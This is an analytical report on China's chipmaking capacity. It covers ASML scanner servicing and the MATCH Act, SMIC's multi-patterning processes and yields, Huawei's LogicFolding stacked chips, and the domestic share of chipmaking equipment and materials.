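For now, China's advanced chips depend on scanners that ASML has already delivered. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that more than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese fabs. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. AI Futures Project counts about 180 imported DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. Neither source gives the number of immersion scanners. Even if only half of the 300 are immersion scanners, Aishengna would need more than seven years to build as many at 20 machines a year.

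These scanners need constant upkeep, so ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' fabs to calibrate the machines, carry out preventive maintenance and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but American toolmakers such as Lam Research and Applied Materials are not.

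If ASML stopped servicing machines in China, Huawei's existing ones could become obsolete within a few years, according to FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that wants a ban on servicing. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the affected tools could be unusable within one year. But ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would suddenly stop. Most of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese and live there, so chipmakers could hire them. ASML also sends some specialists from the Netherlands, who would be harder to replace.

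Spare parts would probably be a bigger problem than engineers. The laser in a DUV scanner wears out, for example, and a replacement usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply an alternative. Unauthorised suppliers also sell copies of many parts. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs are already using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines.

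A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than a sudden stop, with fabs stripping some scanners to keep others running. Losses could still outpace domestic production. If China lost a tenth of a 300-machine fleet each year, or 30 machines, that would exceed the 20 that Aishengna hopes to build in 2027. Each of those 20 would also do less work than an existing scanner, at least at first.

### The MATCH Act and Dutch export licences

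The proposed ban on servicing is part of the MATCH Act, a US bill that members of both parties introduced in April 2026. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If they refused, the US Commerce Department would have to impose its own controls on their companies' machines, which it could do because those machines rely on American technology. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill would restrict spare parts and technical support for the listed Chinese companies, as well as sales to them.

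The bill's details differ between versions. According to Stanciuc (2026), in The Next Web's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, it gives the allies 150 days to comply. The revised April text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives them 240 days, with a possible extension of 60. It would require a licence for servicing and would expire after five years. ChinaTalk expects the act to make the controls almost permanent, but this version would not.

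The revised text could also hurt Aishengna. It states that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components, and it names optics, lasers and DUV light sources as possible items to control. If Japan adopted similar controls, Aishengna could lose imported parts just as Chinese fabs began to need its scanners as replacements.

The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version, and by July senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego said in December that the bill was too broad and might not be included in the defence bill. If Congress passed the House text in January 2027, the 240 days would end around September. Chinese fabs could spend those months stockpiling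 machines and parts, a risk that the House text mentions.

Until then, the Dutch government decides what ASML may ship. Since 2023 it has required licences for some of the more advanced immersion machines. The rules still let some Chinese fabs import the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. The Dutch government wants to keep these decisions for itself. Its foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners", and its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington in December to try to stop it.

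ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying this because ASML earns a large part of its revenue in China, but SMEE's history partly supports him. SMEE sold few scanners for two decades while Chinese fabs could choose ASML's, and Yuliangsheng got its test at SMIC only after export controls had narrowed that choice. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and push ASML out anyway. Unlike the earlier controls, a ban on parts and servicing could also disrupt the working fabs that Aishengna needs to test its scanners, because those fabs run on ASML's machines.

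## SMIC's 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips made without EUV

SMIC makes China's most advanced chips on ASML's immersion scanners, which cannot print lines at a pitch below about 76 nm in one exposure. The finest wires in the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that Huawei launched in November 2025, have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which SMIC achieves through multi-patterning. This technique has allowed SMIC to reach roughly the transistor density that TSMC reached in 2020. However, most of the large AI chips on each SMIC wafer don't work.

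### How spacers divide the pitch

The simplest kind of multi-patterning splits a layer's lines between two exposures, so any overlay error makes the gaps uneven. For the densest layers, chipmakers use self-aligned double patterning (SADP), in which the thickness of a film sets the position of the extra lines. To make lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, a fab would go through these steps:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and an etching tool trims them to a width of 20 nm. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
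2. A deposition tool covers the tops and sides of the mandrels, and the floor between them, with a film 20 nm thick.
3. An etching tool that cuts straight down removes the film from the tops and the floor. The film on the sides is much taller, so it survives as thin upright walls, or spacers.
4. Another etch removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers standing.
5. The fab uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

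Each mandrel leaves two spacers, so the pitch falls from 80 nm to 40 nm.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) does this twice. The fab copies the first spacers into another temporary layer, where the copies serve as mandrels for a second set. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) concluded in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that SMIC uses this method to make its transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm, the first spacers reduce it to 64 nm, and the second to 32 nm. If the first mandrels were 48 nm wide and both spacer films were 16 nm thick, the final lines and gaps would all be 16 nm wide.

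Starting from 76 nm, SADP can reach a pitch of 38 nm and SAQP, in theory, 19 nm.

### What the extra steps add

Spacers form a closed loop around each mandrel, but a circuit needs separate lines that end in particular places. The fab therefore needs extra masks and exposures to cut the loops. An EUV scanner can use one mask to print a layer with a 40 nm pitch, including the line ends. SADP needs one mask for the mandrels and at least one more for the cuts. With SAQP, neighbouring cuts are often too close together for a single exposure, so the fab has to divide them among several masks.

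If a layer needs one mandrel mask and three cut masks, each wafer needs four exposures. An immersion scanner that exposes 330 wafers an hour would then finish about 80, compared with 140 for ASML's 2018 EUV scanner. That slowdown is tolerable, and an immersion scanner is much cheaper. The other machines add more to the cost. Each round of spacers needs a deposition step and several etches, with cleaning and measurement in between, and each cut needs its own resist, exposure and etch. Every step takes time and can add defects.

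Spacers also replace one kind of alignment error with another. If the mandrels in the 40 nm example came out 22 nm wide instead of 20 nm, the gaps would alternate between 22 and 18 nm, however well the scanner aligned the layers. With SAQP, errors from both rounds combine. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires in the Kirin 9030 alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm wide, which they attribute to SAQP.

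The cuts still depend on overlay. For a cut to remove one line and spare its neighbour, its edge has to land in the gap between them. An edge aimed at the middle of a 20 nm gap can be off by 10 nm in either direction, but in a 16 nm gap by only 8 nm. That margin has to cover overlay error, errors in the size of the cut and unevenness in the lines. A scanner with an overlay of 2.5 nm leaves room for the other errors, while one with 5 nm could use up most of the margin.

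### From 14 nm to N+3

SMIC names the processes that follow its 14 nm node N+1, N+2 and N+3, so outsiders have to work out which nodes they correspond to. Xie Zhifeng, one of SMIC's founders, says Chinese processors perform at "7-nanometer and 5-nanometer levels", according to *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). He argues that performance matters more than the name of the node. The table compares the processes by density instead.

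| SMIC's process | Chips known by | Closest TSMC process | TSMC's volume production | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 2019 | 16 nm | 2015 | 4 |
| N+1 | 2022 | N7 | 2018 | Up to 4 |
| N+2 | 2023 (Kirin 9000s) | N7 | 2018 | 5 |
| N+3 | 2025 (Kirin 9030) | N6 | 2020 | 5 |
| N+4 | Perhaps 2028 | N5 | 2020 | 8 |

The last row is a forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970, an AI chip due in late 2028. SMIC might make phone processors with N+4 sooner, which would shorten the lag by a year or so.

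The five-year lag for N+3 slightly understates SMIC's gap with TSMC, because N6 was a modest revision of N7 and TSMC began making chips with the much denser N5 in the same year as N6. Huawei's last flagship phone processor from TSMC, the Kirin 9000 of 2020, used N5. For the Kirin 9000s in 2023, Huawei had to go back to a 7 nm-class process. SMIC still has no process as dense as N5.

SMIC's first 7 nm processes also followed a proven route, because TSMC had made N7 without EUV. With N+3, SMIC went beyond N7 and had to use quadruple patterning for its finest wires. Intel had already tried something similar with its 10 nm process, which it planned for 2016 but did not ship in volume until 2019, partly because multi-patterning was difficult. SMIC therefore knew that the method could work and that reaching a good yield could take years.

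### Liang Mong Song and the engineers from TSMC and Samsung

Liang Mong Song, SMIC's co-chief executive, helped Samsung catch up with TSMC before he joined SMIC in 2017. He had worked at TSMC for 17 years, then went to Samsung, which got its 14 nm process into production slightly before TSMC's 16 nm. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that he had leaked TSMC's trade secrets to Samsung. SMIC's best process was 28 nm when he arrived, and two years later the company was producing 14 nm chips.

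In December 2020 Liang tried to resign over a boardroom appointment, but he stayed at SMIC. In his resignation letter, which Chinese media published, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed every process from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years. He thought most companies would have needed ten or more. He was defending his record, but the chips that appeared over the next three years broadly support his account.

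SMIC had recruited from TSMC long before Liang arrived. TSMC accused it of poaching more than 100 employees and asking some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC settled for $175 million in 2005, then agreed in 2009 to pay another $200 million and give TSMC shares in SMIC.

These hires brought SMIC people who had already solved many of the same problems. Until late 2020, SMIC could also buy almost any American or Japanese tool, and the Dutch government was blocking only its EUV scanner. An entrant that hired equally good engineers today but could not buy those tools would probably be slower.

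### Inside the Kirin 9030

Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis cut thin slices through a Kirin 9030 Pro and photographed them with an electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same with the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6.

To compare the two processes, they measured standard cells, the small blocks from which designers build logic circuits. A cell's area depends on its height and the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. They then calculated transistor density from two common cells, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a circuit that stores one bit at 40%.

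| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Lowest wiring layer (M0), pitch | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Second layer (M1), pitch | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Third layer (M2), pitch | 40 nm | About 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

SMIC's 5% density advantage comes entirely from its shorter cells, since the gate pitch is the same. SMIC shortened the cells partly by putting the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate instead of beside it, which TSMC did not do on N6. SMIC also used only two fins per transistor, which saves space but reduces the current. TSMC offers N6 customers a choice of a dense two-fin cell and a faster three-fin cell, while Ahmad and Wagner found only the two-fin type in the Kirin 9030.

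SMIC needs more difficult patterning than N6 to reach this density. Its M0 layer requires self-aligned quadruple patterning, while N6 needs no more than double patterning on any layer. SMIC's M1 and M2 layers are at or near the 38 nm limit of self-aligned double patterning, so SMIC cannot shrink them much without quadruple patterning.

SMIC's M0 pitch attracted attention because Intel's newest processors, made on its 18A process, have a looser M0 pitch of 36 nm. But M0 wires only connect points inside a cell, and Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, so it can pack transistors closely without such a fine M0 pitch. Overall, N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A's densest cells. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* also rejects M0 pitch as a measure of which company is ahead.

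In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025), a second laboratory, TechInsights, judged N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. This is consistent with Ahmad and Wagner's figures, in which N+3 is about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5.

The Kirin 9030's energy efficiency is much worse than its density suggests. A fab can match another's density without its transistors being as fast at the same voltage. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 W, while Apple's current low-power core is more than five times as efficient, doing 20% more integer work on 1 W. Even the fast core in Apple's 2020 M1 chip is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power. Not all of this gap is due to SMIC, because Apple also designs better cores and uses newer TSMC processes. But two of Huawei's three types of core could not hold their rated top speed, which Ahmad and Wagner think may be due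 to heat, power or stability.

### How much further SMIC can go

Ahmad and Wagner also worked out a theoretical next node, N+4, that SMIC could make without EUV. Its cells would be 198 nm high with a gate pitch of 54 nm, giving 137.8 million transistors per mm², which matches TSMC's N5. To connect such small cells, SMIC would have to tighten the M2 pitch to about 35 nm, which requires SAQP. M1 would probably need SAQP too, unless SMIC accepted a looser M1 pitch that gave designers less freedom. Each change looks feasible alone, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3.

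Their N+5 would move power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, raising transistor density to 163.6 million per mm², similar to that of Intel 18A's faster, less dense cells. SMIC would have to thin each wafer, flip it and align new features with the transistors on the other side.

The density gain from each step is also small. Judging by cell dimensions, N+3 is about 22% denser than N+2, and N+4 and N+5 would each add roughly 20%. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its 2026 AI chips, at 224 million transistors per mm². At 20% a step, SMIC would need nearly four steps beyond N+3 to match it, but Ahmad and Wagner describe only two.

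N+4 matters most for the governance proposals because it would give China the density of the 5 nm process used to make most AI chips, perhaps in 2028, without an EUV scanner. But SMIC would also have to make the chips in quantity.

### Yield on a large AI chip

SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders rely on leaks and analysts' estimates. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* gives a yield figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* gives Morgan Stanley's figure. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* covers Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that also depends on SMIC. Epoch AI assumes a yield for a phone processor and calculates the yield of AI chips from that.

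The last column below applies the yield formula backwards to find the density of defects. For the AI chips it assumes an area of 665 mm², the size of each of the two processor dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and some chips contain several.)

| Estimate | Product | Yield | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, early 2025 | 7 nm chips | 20% | 0.24 |
| Morgan Stanley, for the end of 2025 | Huawei's AI chips | 30% | 0.18 |
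| Tom's Hardware, on Cambricon's plans for 2026 | Cambricon's AI chips | About 20% | 0.24 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Phone processor of 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) | 0.26 |

These estimates agree surprisingly well, although some may come from the same industry rumours. They put SMIC's defect density at two to three times the 0.09 defects per cm² of TSMC's early 7 nm production. For a 6 cm² AI processor, SMIC's yield would be 21% to 34%, compared with 58% at TSMC's defect density. The implied densities include more than physical defects, because Cambricon also has to reject working chips that miss their target speed or voltage.

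Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. The Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026, has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each. At 0.26 defects per cm², about 35% of these dies would work, compared with 18% of the 910C's larger dies. A wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger ones, so it would yield enough working dies for about twenty-five 950s or seven 910Cs, before packaging losses. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* treats smaller dies with advanced packaging as the way for Chinese companies to achieve reasonable yields and large volumes. But the 950 contains less silicon, and Epoch AI puts its performance at about half that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

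An unconfirmed press report reposted on SemiWiki forecast a yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5 nm process and prices 50% above TSMC's. The report gave no chip size, so the yield is hard to interpret.

### How many wafers SMIC can make

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at more than twice the output that TrendForce, relying on reporting by Nikkei, gives for all of China in *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

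| Estimate | Covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, early 2025 | SMIC's 7 nm target for the end of 2025 | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | All of China, 7 nm and possibly 5 nm class | Under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |

Huawei's needs offer a rough check. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take about 3,600 wafers a month at twenty-five chips per wafer. If Huawei also needed 40 million phone processors a year, those would take nearly 11,000 more wafers a month at the 70% yield that Epoch AI assumes. The total is about 14,000, which fits Nikkei's figure better. Huawei is not the only customer, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*,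 count fifteen companies competing for wafers. But if SMIC were producing 60,000 wafers a month, it would be odd for Huawei to be as short of capacity as it says it is. Huawei's Richard Yu told reporters in September 2026 that China's advanced capacity "remains very limited" and that phones and AI chips compete for it, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

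One explanation is that Patel and colleagues counted equipment that SMIC had installed but could not yet run at full output. Idle machines are a less likely explanation, because SMIC as a whole used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*).

Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 is not a direct measure of SMIC's production, because Huawei could also use dies made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascend chips that year, but it had obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in violation of export controls. They expected this stock to run out by mid-2026, after which Huawei would depend on SMIC for new dies. They also forecast that high-bandwidth memory supply, rather than SMIC's capacity, would then limit the number of finished chips.

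Beijing's longer-term target is to add capacity for 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, or roughly 100,000 a month each year, according to some of Nikkei's sources. In 2025 SMIC invested $8.1 billion and added capacity for about 50,000 300 mm wafers a month across all its nodes, most of them older, according to TrendForce. If each advanced wafer needed 40 immersion exposures and a scanner managed 4,000 a day, making 500,000 wafers a month would take about 167 scanners. At its planned rate of 20 a year, Aishengna would need more than eight years to build that many, even if its machines worked as well as ASML's.

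SMIC can still make money from an expensive process. Its third-quarter profit in 2026 more than doubled from a year earlier, on record revenue of $3.19 billion (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC can therefore afford to keep going, which Nikon could not do with EUV. But the profit is weak evidence of what a 7 nm chip costs to make, because most of SMIC's business is in older chips and Huawei cannot take its orders to TSMC.

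### Passing the process to Hua Hong

SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company with a 7 nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, because the government told it to. Hua Hong can reportedly now make 7 nm-class chips and aims for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

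Hua Hong has concentrated on older nodes, so its progress will show how quickly a less experienced fab can learn an advanced process with SMIC's help. The licence gives it a workable sequence of steps, but it still has to tune hundreds of them on its own machines. A few thousand wafers a month would be a useful start, but only Hua Hong's yield would show how much of SMIC's experience it had gained through the licence.

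Huawei is also building capacity. Patel and colleagues describe a network of fabs that they believe Huawei owns and staffs, and estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. TrendForce names PengXinWei, a company in southern China linked to Huawei, as a base for Huawei's research and pilot production. If several companies master the process, sanctions on SMIC alone will do less to limit China's output. But more fabs will add little output if they all compete for the same scanners and spare parts.

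### LogicFolding: stacking logic instead of shrinking it

Since SMIC cannot shrink its transistors much further, Huawei wants to stack one layer of logic on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. The fab makes two dies and bonds them face to face, joining tiny copper pads on one directly to pads on the other. These joints are so close together that designers can treat them almost like another layer of wiring and split a circuit between the two dies. A signal can then travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the chip on a long wire. Long wires are slow and need amplifying circuits, so shortening them saves time, power and space.

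*Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) reports that Huawei announced the first such phone chip in a paper in July 2026. The chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale that October in Huawei's most expensive Mate 90 phones. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes how the technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut one open. The upper die appears to use N+3 and carries most of the computing circuits. The lower die appears to use the older N+2 and holds the chip's external connections and its caches, which store data close to the circuits that need it. About 80,000 vertical wires pass through the lower die and take up 8% of its usable area.

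Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, questions how much logic Huawei has stacked, because the lower die is mostly cache and external connections. For years, AMD has sold processors with cache on a separate bonded die. Huawei's version has much denser connections and splits each major block between the two dies, but it is still some way from two full layers of logic.

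Huawei puts the density of the Kirin 9050 Pro at 238 million transistors per mm², up from 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro. He Tingbo, who heads its semiconductor business, equates this with three years of ordinary shrinking, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). But Huawei counts the transistors in both dies and divides by the area of one. Each die measures about 121 mm², so the chip uses 241 mm² of silicon and has only 119 million transistors per mm² of it. By the same method of counting, that is 23% lower than in the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei fitted in about a third more transistors by using about 70% more silicon.

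Huawei's single-layer figures are also higher than SemiAnalysis's because the two count differently. Ahmad and Wagner converted Huawei's targets to their own measure, but both columns below still count stacked layers against a single footprint.

| Year | Huawei's figure, millions per mm² | Ahmad and Wagner's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (no stacking) | 155 | 114 |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| 2031 | 400 | 295 |

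Huawei compares its 2031 target with a 1.4 nm process, but a foundry's figure for such a process would normally describe a single layer, and other companies can stack their chips too. Using Huawei's method, Ahmad and Wagner calculate a density of 460 million for AMD's MI450X, an AI chip due in 2026 with two stacked layers from TSMC. Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million on the same measure. Epoch AI notes that two layers of SMIC's current logic could reach at most about 310 million in Huawei's units, so reaching 400 million would need a third layer, denser transistors or both.

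Huawei claims that the new chip's fast processor cores use 41% less power for the same performance (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). It also claims a 13% higher top speed, but Epoch AI points out that the chip cannot do both at once, because Huawei measured the power saving at a lower speed and voltage. Even so, Bernstein analysts estimate that the improvement has cut Huawei's gap with Apple in phone chips from about four years to three, according to 凤凰网.

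The method uses more wafers per chip, and Huawei is short of wafers. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer would provide about 310 working Kirin 9030s. Before any losses in bonding, the fab would get about 190 Kirin 9050 Pros for each wafer used if it could test every die and bond only the good ones, or 140 if it bonded them untested. Huawei can accept this for an expensive phone, and 凤凰网 suggests that a low overall yield may be why only the top models have the chip.

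It would be much harder to accept for AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone processors work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. If the fab bonded such dies without testing them first, only about one stack in a hundred would work. A large AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 W for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other. Huawei therefore plans three more generations of stacked phone chips before it uses LogicFolding in an Ascend in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic from TSMC's 1.6 nm process two years earlier.

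## China's supply of other chipmaking tools and materials

SMIC's 7 nm lines use ASML's scanners and also rely on American and Japanese machines for steps such as etching, deposition and inspection, so a Chinese scanner alone would not make the lines independent of foreign equipment. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan*, count about 190 types of wafer-processing tool. A 28 nm line needs about 120 of them and a 14 nm line about 140. Each new generation needs 10 to 20% more types than the last, so a 7 nm line probably needs at least 155.

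### What the domestic shares measure

The most widely quoted figures come from the China Semiconductor Industry Association. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports that the domestic share of chipmaking equipment rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the 30% target. It is unclear what this is a share of. One Tom's Hardware article describes it as a share of purchases, but another, *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*, describes it as a share of the equipment in use.

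The ten-point rise is much more likely to describe purchases than the whole stock of equipment. If Chinese fabs had expanded their stock by a fifth during 2025, about 85% of the new equipment would have needed to be Chinese to raise the Chinese share of the whole stock by that much. Yet Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three big American toolmakers, together earned $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years.

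Other estimates are lower. Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026), in *China Semicap*, an analysis for the brokerage Bernstein, put the domestic share at 21% in 2025, and Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts it at 23.2%. Lin and colleagues count only tools for processing wafers, so part of the gap may come from packaging and test tools. Ye and colleagues put Chinese toolmakers' total 2024 sales at 85.3 billion yuan, about 24% of the $49.5 billion that China spent on wafer-fab equipment that year. This is close to the association's 25% for 2024, but the sales figure probably includes packaging and test tools.

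| Type of tool | World leaders | Industry association, 2025 | Lin and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment | | 35% | 21% |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Over 40% | 31% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Over 40% | 27% |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis | No figure | 13% |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | 25% | 10% |
| Lithography | ASML | 18% | Among the lowest |

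Both sets of figures combine all nodes, so it is hard to tell from them which chips the Chinese tools can make. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking tools* (May 2026) gives a very different figure for the same lithography share, below 5%. Lin and colleagues also found that Lam Research's revenue in China grew by 36% in 2025. They think this was mainly because most of the new demand came from advanced logic fabs, where Lam has a higher share. So even in etching, one of China's strongest categories, its most advanced fabs were still buying heavily from an American company.

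### The 50% rule

Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) reports that the government requires half the equipment for new capacity to be Chinese, but relaxes this rule for advanced production lines because China does not yet make all the tools they need. The rule is unpublished, but chipmakers seeking approval to build or expand a plant are told to prove through their procurement tenders that they will meet it. Officials usually reject applications that fall short. One of Reuters' sources said the eventual aim is 100%.

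The government wants a 70% domestic share for mature processes by 2027, according to TrendForce. Yole Group expects only 39% across all equipment in 2030. If Yole is right, either the exemptions will remain large or many fabs will miss the targets.

### Etching, deposition, cleaning, implantation and inspection

Chinese companies made 11% of world sales of dry-etching tools, which use plasma, in 2024, up nine percentage points in five years, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). American companies had 59% and Japanese companies 29%. Naura and AMEC, China's two leading toolmakers, had about 5% each.

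China's share of the market for deposition tools was 7%. Naura had 10% of the market for tools that deposit metal and other films by physical means, but Chinese companies together had less than 1% in atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. This is a serious gap for SMIC because chipmakers typically use atomic layer deposition for the spacers in multi-patterning, and an uneven spacer film produces uneven wires.

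Japanese companies have long led in wafer-cleaning equipment. Analysts cited by Reuters estimate that China now supplies about half of its own equipment for cleaning wafers and removing resist. In dry resist stripping, CSET found that China and Japan each had 35% of world sales, but much of China's share comes from Mattson, an American company that a Chinese state investor bought in 2016.

Chinese ion implanters are further behind, though Lin and colleagues estimate that Chinese suppliers' sales of doping tools grew by 86% in 2025. Naura recorded its first revenue from these tools that year. Inspection tools may be the hardest to do without, since engineers need them to find faults in all the other tools.

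Lin and colleagues also single out the track, a machine beside the scanner that coats wafers with resist and develops the resist after exposure. Tracks and lithography have the lowest domestic share. Every exposure needs a track, so a fab with Chinese scanners could still depend on Japan's Tokyo Electron, which dominates the track market.

Even Chinese-branded machines may contain foreign parts. Ye and colleagues write that Chinese makers of parts such as vacuum pumps, flow meters, radio-frequency power supplies and seals still struggle to meet toolmakers' requirements for precision and reliability.

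### AMEC, Naura and SiCarrier

AMEC was founded in 2004. By 2015 its etchers were good enough to affect American policy. After a submission from SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association, the US government found that China could supply comparable plasma etchers in quantities that made US export controls on them ineffective (Federal Register, 2015). SEMI's members had an interest in this finding because they wanted to sell more etchers in China, but AMEC's later sales support it. In July 2018 China Securities Journal (2018) reported that AMEC was on TSMC's list of equipment suppliers for 7 nm, then the newest node. AMEC therefore took about 14 years from its founding to supply the leading foundry at the newest node.

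AMEC's progress at 5 nm is less clear. TrendForce reported that TSMC had verified AMEC's 5 nm etching tools in 2018, but in January 2026 it said that a 5 nm AMEC etcher had recently entered validation at TSMC. These may be different tools, and TSMC has not publicly confirmed how much it uses them. A fab also etches many materials and shapes, so approval for one step does not mean that AMEC can replace Lam Research at every step.

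By June 2026 AMEC had 8,800 processing chambers on more than 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). The company hopes to be among the world's top-tier toolmakers by 2035, 31 years after its founding.

Naura, which grew out of two Beijing companies founded in 2001, took longer to reach 7 nm but sells a wider range of tools. It made more than 60% of the furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines, and by 2025 it was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Naura's etchers had recently come into use at 14 nm and that it was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line, 24 years after its two predecessors were founded.

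Naura probably spent many of those years waiting for a customer. A former employee told Reuters that SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the export restrictions of 2023. The 7 nm test came about two years later. Naura also learned from the machines it was replacing by making wafer holders for Lam Research tools that Lam could no longer service.

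SiCarrier, the Huawei spin-off that owns the scanner maker Yuliangsheng, was founded in 2021. In March 2025 it showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair in Shanghai. By September it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) of orders. If most of the tools work in production, SiCarrier has developed them far faster than AMEC or Naura developed theirs, but showing them at a trade fair doesn't prove that they work. Gerald Yin, AMEC's chief executive, says even the biggest toolmakers need two to three years to tune a new system at a leading fab.

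### Why resists have lagged behind

TrendForce reported in March 2026 that Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the country's KrF and ArF resists, which are used in DUV scanners. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gave the same share in July for ArF immersion resist, which SMIC needs at 7 nm. TrendForce also reported that Chinese companies' EUV resists were still in research and development. China's state EUV resist project had already passed its official review in 2018.

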